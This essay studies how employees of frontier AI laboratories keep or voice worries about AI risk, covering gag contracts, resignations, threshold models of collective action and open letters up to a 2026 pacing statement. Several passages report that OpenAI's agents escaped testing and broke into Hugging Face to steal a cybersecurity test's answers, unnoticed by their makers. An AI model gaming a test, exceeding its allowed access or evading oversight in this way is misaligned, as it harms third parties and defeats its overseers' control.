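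The 82% figure has no comparison group, and plenty of nurses and accountants have presumably kept an objection to themselves in a meeting too. Unless the agency drew its respondents at random from a known list of AI staff, the figure describes only the people who answered. They may have been unusually worried, since 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities. That is about twice the share of AI Impacts' respondents who wanted slower progress in December 2024, although opinion may have shifted since then.

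The survey is reasonable evidence that some people in the industry keep concerns to themselves, partly for the sake of money and reputation. It can't show how common this is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Contracts, shares and reputations

Contracts can keep employees quiet even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Its paperwork allowed it to cancel the vested equity (the part already earned) of anyone who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox published the terms, Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, though the threat alone could still have kept people quiet. The company then released former staff from the promise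 not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo signed it, as did Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested money.
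- They would give staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Some signatories of the July 2026 statement also withheld their names.

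Two years later, some Google DeepMind staff in Britain still had contracts that barred them for life from criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC about the restriction on October 21, 2026, and said she had resigned over Google's military work. On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month for a similar reason, posted the clause online. He said he had raised it in a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

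Current staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it, where some posted an emoji that read "1984". On October 30, an executive told them Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later, the company said it had stopped including the post-employment ban in new contracts. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too.

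It is doubtful whether Google could enforce the clause in court. If it could not, one employee said, the reason for the clause "is to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 prevents such clauses from stopping a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a danger to health and safety or one of several other failures. A researcher who revealed that the company had hidden a failed safety test would probably have a much better claim than one who wrote that it was moving too fast. Disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions than those to an employer or regulator.

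California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to what the 2024 signatories wanted. It protects employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. It covers reports to the authorities or inside the company, but not to journalists. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. In the European Union, whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act, but an employee may worry about a danger that the Act does not address.

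Companies can also control what their staff publish. In 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, who led its AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru objected, and her employment ended soon afterwards. Google said she had resigned, while she said it had fired her. Researchers who expect a similar dispute may not write the paper at all, and outsiders are unlikely to find out.

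People may stay silent to protect their reputations even when no contract requires it. Liguori said that "people are scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk." Few companies can train frontier models, so a researcher known as a troublemaker has few other places to do the same work.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving at once, which gives voice time to work.

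Complaining to managers tends to work better when they think the person complaining might leave. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. He is an advocate who wants more staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out. But resignations can also weaken dissent inside an organisation. Hirschman noted that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the critics it most needs.

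Kirsch says that objecting inside DeepMind achieved nothing at first. After he and Liguori left and spoke publicly, Google promised in less than two weeks not to enforce its lifetime ban on criticism against people who leave. Google may have changed the terms for new hires before the publicity, since its spokesperson said only that this had happened "recently". Still, the episode shows why such a ban matters, because it lets people object internally or leave quietly but stops them from leaving and explaining why.

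Hirschman also saw that exit is harder when an organisation's product affects everyone. People who dislike their car can switch brands and have nothing more to do with the first, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in a country at war. An official who opposes the war may therefore stay on to prevent something worse, and this reason will seem stronger as things deteriorate. A worried AI developer is in much the same position, because leaving a laboratory does not protect the developer from what it builds.

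### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, then left the industry. A 27-year-old from Britain who had studied mathematics, he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays what he told the *Wall Street Journal*, says he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

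He announced his resignation on X on September 8, and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "gambling with our lives". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks. At Anthropic, he said, people understood the risks well but were racing to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, describes this as Anthropic's belief that it is the only responsible laboratory.

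Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces much of the thread in Turkish. In a more hopeful part, Coxon said he thought the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on the pace of development. He thought preventing a global race might require more drastic steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He asked researchers still at the laboratories whether they would keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions.

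In a passage quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but tell him privately that they are afraid.

Coxon, who had worked at both companies, was in effect alleging preference falsification. But Coxon named nobody, and "could" is vague enough that a researcher who puts the chance at 2% and one who puts it at 60% might both agree with the sentence.

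Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) summarises a November Axios article, which cited more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Two dozen people is a lot for a news story but a small fraction of the two companies' thousands of staff, and those who talk to reporters are unlikely to be typical.

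The best-known reply to Coxon came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed there. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote the next day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

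It is striking that a senior employee said this on the record, but the statement is weak evidence that Coxon had exposed a hidden belief, because Hubinger had written about such dangers for years. In 2022, Michael and colleagues cited a 2019 paper of his among the possible reasons NLP researchers feared a catastrophe.

Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether to stay. Stanciuc calls the situation a trap, in which everyone involved appears to believe the risk is real but nobody thinks they can stop alone, because the lead would pass to whoever is least worried. Hirschman described similar reasoning in officials who stay on to prevent something worse. The argument could be right, but staff at every laboratory can make it about every other laboratory, so it gives no one a reason to stop.

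Palisade Research also interviewed other people who stayed, including the DeepMind researcher who called his own estimate of the risk "ridiculously high", so alarm doesn't always lead to silence or resignation. Palisade says its participants are not representative, so the interviews can't show how many people stay and hide their fears, or how many stay because they have none.

### Whether a resignation changes anyone else's mind

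A worried employee's departure slightly lowers the average worry among the remaining staff, as in the example of the split laboratory, but persuading a single colleague would make up for it. The loss of access probably matters more. Coxon can no longer object to a training run before it starts, and Anthropic can give his job to someone with fewer doubts.

How much his colleagues learned from his resignation depends on what they already knew. A teammate who had eaten lunch with him for months would have learned little about his opinions, but might have been surprised by how strongly he held them, since giving up a job at a frontier laboratory is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. Someone on another team who shared his worry and thought it was rare would have learned more. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his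 posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. People at the laboratories could therefore assume their colleagues had read them, which probably made the subject easier to raise at work.

A resignation can also discourage others from objecting. If everyone who objects leaves, those who remain may decide that they can't both object and stay, and new staff may never meet anyone who objects. Colleagues may also find it easier to dismiss a critic who no longer sees the company's latest results.

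Coxon accepted that his departure would not slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, and presented it as one more insider speaking out. Reporter.gr describes his departure as one of the first from Anthropic over AI safety, though a safety researcher who left earlier in the year to write poetry had warned on leaving that the world was in danger.

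In the same month, Demis Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chairman, supported a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems over the summer, which could explain both men's position without any influence from Coxon.

The Metasurvey's method could help settle the question. A laboratory could regularly ask its staff, anonymously, how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are, then compare the answers from before and after a prominent resignation. If staff became more worried themselves, the resignation may have persuaded them. If only their estimates of their colleagues' worry rose, it had probably corrected a misperception. If neither changed but more people began to speak up in meetings, it may have made them less afraid to say what they already thought.

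## How an open letter gathers signatures

People who sign an open letter share the risk, whereas an employee who resigns in protest bears it alone. Each signer is safer if many others sign too, so the first signatures are the hardest to get. Organisers therefore think carefully about who signs first and how much people can see of one another's decisions.

### From the draft to the public list

The pause letter of March 2023 is a useful example, partly because some of the process went wrong. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI's staff wrote the text. They consulted Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).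 Everyone else first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign it.

FLI then approached researchers and people in industry personally. It had hundreds of signatures weeks before publication, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the early signatories. FLI planned to keep the letter under embargo until publication, but someone shared it on social media early, and pranksters started adding names.

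Gorrell reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman and Bill Gates then appeared at the top of the list, though neither had signed. FLI removed them and told Gorrell it had tightened its checks, but Altman's name came back after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule's name seems to have appeared too. With more than 1,100 names on display, FLI stopped showing new ones so that its staff could catch up. Anyone who believed Altman's signature was real would have thought that the head of OpenAI wanted his own company to stop. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that some of the names shocked them and that they didn't trust any of the list.

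The Future of Life Institute (2016) describes two levels of checking on its signature page for an earlier letter. Every name it publishes must pass an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its vetting team. It calls a signature "verified" only if the institute has also been in direct contact with the signatory or can link to the signatory's own public declaration.

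Most signatures arrive after publication. The pause letter had more than 1,800 by March 31, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and FLI now gives the total as 31,810. Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote within two months of publication, put it at over 50,000. Their figure may include signatures that FLI had not yet checked.

### Why one missing person can stop a crowd

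People deciding whether to sign often look at how many others already have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such decisions simply, using thresholds. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will, the point where the benefits of acting start to outweigh the drawbacks. Unlike people in an information cascade, someone with a high threshold need not think that the earlier signatories know better. They may have agreed with the letter all along and only want others to sign with them.

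Granovetter's main example was a riot. Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins in, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in and the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Yet Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

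The same reasoning works for any crowd. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have acted by round *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the process stops when *r* no longer changes. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the formula gives about four rioters. If it is 13, practically everyone riots, because the wider spread puts slightly more people at the low end. The average is exactly the same in both crowds.

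The number of signatures on a letter is a poor guide to how many people agree with it. If ten people at a laboratory would sign regardless of who else had, and 500 others would sign only once they saw 20 names, the letter would get ten signatures.

Thresholds also depend on what people have to lose. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to wait for more colleagues to join a strike than tenured teachers would. By the same logic, tenured professors should sign AI letters earlier than staff at AI labs, who could lose their jobs and shares. The pause letter fits this prediction, since Fortune (2023) noted on March 30 that nobody from OpenAI had signed. But OpenAI's staff may also have declined to sign because they disagreed with the demand that their employer stop.

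The model makes people unrealistically rigid, because someone with a threshold of 2 will wait forever if only one person has acted. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave people a probability of acting that rises as they approach their threshold. At one of their settings, a person who is one short of the threshold has a 45% chance of acting in each round, so the crowd with the gap would soon get past it. They found that a little randomness like this makes the outcome depend less on exactly who is in the crowd. Real people are surely at least a little random, so a single missing person probably doesn't stop many letters from gathering signatures, but a wider gap still could.

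### The first names and conditional pledges

Organisers can close a gap in thresholds by recruiting people privately. In the crowd with nobody at threshold 1, they need to persuade only one more person to act at the start. Two people are then acting, so those with threshold 2 join, and everyone else follows. FLI recruited hundreds of signatories before publishing its letter, so the public never saw a nearly empty list.

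The basic model treats all signatories as equal, but some matter much more than others. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that the main signatories gave it "a potential for public impact". A laboratory employee may care less about famous names than about whether anyone on their own team has signed.

Organisers can also close a gap by collecting private pledges that take effect only when enough others have joined. Each person tells the organisers how many other names must appear alongside theirs, and the organisers publish the longest list that satisfies everyone on it. In the crowd with the gap, that list contains all 100 people, because each of them would be joining 99 others. The method works even if everyone wants to see 50 other names first, although nobody would sign an ordinary public list under that condition.

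The political scientist Michael Chwe (2015) describes a similar system in *Elevating Common Knowledge*. Callisto, then in development, would let survivors of sexual assault upload evidence. It would forward the evidence to the authorities only if someone else reported the same attacker, so nobody would have to be the only accuser.

Laboratory staff who pledged to sign a letter once enough others had joined would have to trust the organisers with a list of names that could damage their careers if it leaked. Pledges to sign are easier to enforce than pledges to stop work, because the organisers can publish the names themselves once enough people have joined, but they can't make anyone stop a training run.

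### Why a public list does more than a private poll

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) argues that people who want to act only if others do need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late. Each may think nobody else knows, until one of them says it aloud.

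Chwe gives the example of two colleagues at opposite ends of a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink, and each wants to get off only if the other does. Suppose the first colleague hears the shout and sees that the second has heard it too, but can't tell whether the second knows that the first heard it. The second may think the first missed the shout and stay on the bus. So the first may stay on as well, though both heard the invitation and would have liked to go together.

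Worried researchers can get stuck in the same way. In the team of ten where seven are worried but everyone sounds relaxed, suppose each of the seven would object to a training run if at least four colleagues did too. Whether they object depends on how they learn about one another's views.

1. If their manager runs an anonymous poll and keeps the result private, they learn nothing.
2. If the manager emails the result to each person separately, all seven know that they are in the majority. But each may wonder whether the others received or read the email.
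3. If the manager announces the result in a meeting, it becomes common knowledge that seven people are worried. They still don't know who the seven are, and answering a poll commits nobody to objecting.
4. If the seven sign a list on the office wall, everyone can see who they are and that they have already taken a risk.

Publishing a poll can achieve part of what an open letter does, but people need a list of names to know who will support them.

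Chwe cites an experiment by Eric Arias in a Mexican village, which tested an audio soap opera against violence towards women. People who listened at home showed no significant change in attitude, but the programme did have an effect when the village played it over a loudspeaker or at community meetings. Chwe attributes this to people knowing that their neighbours had heard it. They may also have talked about it more afterwards. The study covered only one community.

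A researcher who sees an open letter all over the news can assume that colleagues have seen it too, without thinking through chains such as "she knows that I know that she knows". The common objection to the theory, that people don't think through such chains, therefore doesn't apply to open letters.

Chwe also argues that friends who all know one another are slower to pass on news but better at creating common knowledge, because each knows what the others have heard. If he is right, the close circles of friends in the San Francisco Bay Area should be good places to organise a letter.

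The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. One of the aims given in the preamble is "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, that signing was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". In other words, he thought there was pluralistic ignorance in the field and that a public list would help to correct it.

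### What the text says and who will sign it

Every extra claim in an open letter gives some people a reason not to sign. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers has an 80% chance of agreeing with any given claim, regardless of which other claims they accept. About 800 would accept a letter with one claim, but only about 330 would accept every claim in a letter with five. In reality, people who accept one claim about AI risk are more likely to accept another, so the loss is smaller. A short or vague letter still attracts more signatures, but readers learn less from them about what the signers think.

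| Letter | What signatories supported | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Over 11,000 people, including DeepMind's founders, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 people, but nobody from OpenAI in the first days |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio, among others |
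| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | 134,015 people |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI refusing two military uses of their models | Nearly 1,000 of the two companies' staff |

The 2015 letter came out of the Puerto Rico conference, which CSER, a Cambridge centre, had helped to organise. CSER's notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories on January 11, and CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* later reported more than 1,000. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes both LeCun, who has "zero concerns" about extinction, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of it. Both could sign because the text recommends research and makes no claim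 about how likely a disaster is.

The extinction statement mentions a far more alarming outcome but is almost as undemanding. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* notes that the preamble was more than twice as long. The sentence gives no probability or date and doesn't say what anyone should do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. They could agree with the statement and continue to train larger models, but they would have found it much harder to sign the pause letter because it called on their own companies to stop.

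The superintelligence statement, another FLI project, seems to break the pattern because it has both the strongest demand of the five and the most signatures, at 134,000. The frontier laboratories have far fewer researchers than that, so most of the signatures must come from other people. A strong demand may put off developers but attract the public, which makes the totals for different letters hard to compare.

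The conditions for lifting the ban are also open to interpretation. Signatories want it to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably. Someone would have to decide whether to measure that consensus by what scientists privately believe or by what they are willing to sign.

### An employees' letter with anonymous names

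The organisers of the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted signatures only from people who worked at Google or OpenAI. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had refused, and signatories asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to do the same. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the letter refers to the danger that "none of us know where the others stand".

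More than 100 Google AI employees had made a similar demand in a letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The letter showed Dean what they thought, but it was less useful to someone at OpenAI wondering whether Google's staff would support them.

The letter's narrow text probably helped it gather signatures. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* describes another letter at the time that also called on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to be open about their contracts with immigration agencies. An employee who cared only about autonomous weapons might have hesitated to sign that one.

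The organisers, who did not work at the companies, used work email addresses to check that signatories were current employees. They also let people withhold their names from the public, as some signatories of the 2024 right-to-warn letter had done. When the list had passed 450 signatures, about half of the signatories had withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

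Anonymity makes signing less risky, which lowers people's thresholds for signing. But an anonymous signature is also less useful to the next person, who can't tell whether it belongs to a director or an intern, or to anyone they know. Readers have to trust that the organisers verified the signatures properly, and signatories have to trust them not to leak the names.

The Decoder reported an early count of nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. In Engadget's later count, Google had almost 400 and OpenAI had a little over 50. OpenAI's count may have grown so little because people look mainly at colleagues in their own company. Macy and Evtushenko note that a movement can stall if the person next in line to join sees only what a few nearby people are doing. OpenAI is also much smaller than Google, so it may have had fewer willing people left.

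Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the number of signatures at more than 200 on February 27. By March 10, it was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). The number would grow like this if each new signature encouraged others, but it could also do so if all the signers had been willing from the start and merely heard about the letter on different days. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know when each person first saw the letter and how many names were on it at that time.

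### What pause-letter signatories meant

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of MIT asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 contributed and 21 of those gave interviews. They wrote the study for a university course, without peer review, and the quarter who responded may not have been typical. But the interviewees approved how the study presented their views.

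Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Some liked the idea, and others thought it was the wrong step. Baeza-Yates disagreed with the request and the reasons for it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed the 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Many were more worried about misinformation, fraud or lost jobs.

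Some people signed the letter because they wanted someone to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought "a thousand signatures won't make a difference" but that regulators would. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" to be cautious. James Koppel, who worries most about existential risk, would have done a lot to persuade even one person to take the subject more seriously.

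Every signatory who responded thought that AI was developing too fast. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, explained that people sign a letter if, on average, it fits what they believe. The list of signatures was therefore decent evidence that the signatories shared a worry about speed, weak evidence that they supported a six-month pause, and even weaker evidence that they feared extinction.

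The interviews suggest that people may sign a letter they largely disagree with. If so, a long list of claims deters fewer signers than expected, but it is also harder to tell which claims the signers support.

### What followed inside the laboratories

Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who was then at Google, signed the 2015 letter and helped found OpenAI that December. They may have done both because they were already concerned about AI, so this doesn't show that the letter influenced them. The letter also didn't set laboratories any target that anyone could check later.

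No frontier laboratory announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter. Altman complained that it lacked technical nuance, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". If that was already the plan, OpenAI would have behaved the same way without the letter. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that he believed companies had slowed down, but admitted it was impossible to know. The letter clearly started a public argument about AI risk that laboratory staff could hardly have missed, but no survey from before and after seems to show how it affected their views.

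The extinction statement may have made it easier for employees to talk about catastrophe, since their own chief executives had signed it. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly Hendrycks's account. Altman had told the Senate earlier that month that the risks of advanced AI were serious enough to need government intervention, so his signature didn't mark a change in his public position.

After the superintelligence statement, the laboratories kept building more capable systems. Some of their staff may have become more willing to support a slowdown, but the signature count can't show this because most of the signers were members of the public. More than 1,200 employees signed their own statement on pacing in July 2026, but by then they had also seen OpenAI's agents escape.

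"We Will Not Be Divided" had a specific demand, so its results are easier to follow. Its signatories asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences", but OpenAI soon made its own deal with the Pentagon. By March 10, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called Altman's public statements "straight up lies", and Altman appeared to be criticising Amodei in return. Employees of the rival companies cooperated better than their leaders did, and some from Google and OpenAI filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in its legal fight with the government. The letter may have shown them that they had allies, but the dispute itself could also have brought them together.

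Google's staff tried again as their company approached its own deal with the Pentagon. More than 560 of them signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that the signatories included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers.

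## One letter followed through the laboratories: Pacing the Frontier, 2026

In July 2026, staff at rival laboratories signed a statement about how fast their own employers were building AI, whereas the petitions against military contracts had been about what customers might do with it. The organisers published the signatories' names and employers along with dozens of personal comments, and company leaders kept returning to the subject until December. This is probably the best-documented case of a view about risk becoming public inside the laboratories.

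### The week before

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Staff at every laboratory therefore learned that a model could do this and that its makers might not notice. According to Axios, Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

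That same week, many of the companies made a different request to Washington, urging it in a letter dated July 24 not to restrict open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft shepherded the letter and that 235 companies signed it, including OpenAI, which joined late, but not Anthropic. Individuals, not companies, signed the statement on pacing.

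There seems to be no public account of how the pacing statement spread through the laboratories. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) dates the first public talk of a petition to the morning of Tuesday, July 28. By that afternoon the statement was online with more than 1,100 signatures. The organisers are unlikely to have gathered and checked that many names in a few hours, so most people must have signed privately beforehand. If so, more than a thousand employees of competing companies kept the petition almost entirely out of the news until the last day.

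The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Steven Adler, a co-founder of Guidelight, had spent four years at OpenAI. When he announced his departure, he called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025). Encode works on state laws such as California's SB 53. Encode's general counsel also led its scrutiny of OpenAI's restructuring plans, according to the Berkman Klein Center.

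Altman told reporters that OpenAI had also helped to shape the statement's wording, though one of the organisers was a group that had recently been fighting the company over its corporate structure. An employee who knew of the company's help would have had less to fear from signing.

### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If so, the signatories argue, AI could improve faster than anyone can understand or control it, and society might need to buy time. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once.

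"Pacing the Frontier" doesn't ask any company to slow down now, and it doesn't say what would justify a slowdown later. It gives no probability of disaster and doesn't mention extinction. It attributes the claim that automated research may be near to the companies, so someone could doubt that claim and still sign.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them.

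The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the letter's drafting. He thought it worked because it separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one and used the word "pacing" where earlier campaigns had used "pause". The letter also left out the worst dangers. He would have liked it to be more explicit about them, but thought the organisers could not have said more without losing signatures.

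### Who was on the list

Late on July 28, akrolsmir, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list, which then had 1,134 names (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The table shows the figures from that copy next to estimates of the share of each company's staff who had signed.

| Employer | Signatories on July 28 | Share of the list | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
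| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% (as a share of DeepMind) |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

The last column gives rough estimates by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Trask divided each company's signatures by the number of people LinkedIn showed working there: 5,567 at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at DeepMind. LinkedIn's counts are self-reported, so they can include contractors and people who have left but not updated their profiles, and they miss anyone without a profile.

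In the Google figure, Trask also seems to have overstated DeepMind's share by comparing all of Google's signatories with DeepMind's staff alone. Most of those signatories gave their employer simply as "Google", and at least one worked in its cloud business.

His signature counts are also a little high. He searched the web page for each company's name, which would count some people twice because the page repeats a commenter's employer beside the comment. He found 1,095 signatures from the three companies, 41 more than in the copy saved that evening, though some of the difference may be people who signed in between.

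None of this changes the broad picture. If LinkedIn overstated OpenAI's staff by half, the share of its staff who signed would rise only to about 5%, roughly half of Anthropic's. The great majority of staff at each of the three companies had not signed. Some may have disagreed with the statement, and others may never have seen it or may dislike petitions.

The share was much higher at the top of the list. The list began with John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, followed by the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The first 20 names were spread more evenly across companies than the rest, with eight from Anthropic, four each from OpenAI and Google, and three from Meta. They were not in alphabetical order, so the organisers probably chose them to show that senior people at every company supported the letter. The names further down included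 recruiters, account executives and a content producer, so the total is not a count of researchers.

Dario Amodei had signed by that evening, but fellow chief executives Altman, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg had not. Mowshowitz found only one laboratory conspicuously missing, Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, wrote in his newsletter that all the major Western laboratories had senior people on the list, which overlooks xAI. His claim was also limited to Western laboratories, which leaves a larger gap, because no international effort to pace AI could work without Chinese developers.

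Of the signatories, 267, or 24%, withheld their names. At one stage, about half of the signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" had done so, but that letter asked employers to turn down military work, while this one asked nothing of them. About a third of Google's signatories were anonymous, compared with a quarter of Anthropic's and a sixth of OpenAI's. Google's staff may have had more to fear because some DeepMind contracts included a lifetime ban on criticism, though Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, who later exposed the ban, both signed openly. But fear of the employer can't easily explain why anonymity was more common at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, than at OpenAI. Some people may just have wanted to avoid publicity.

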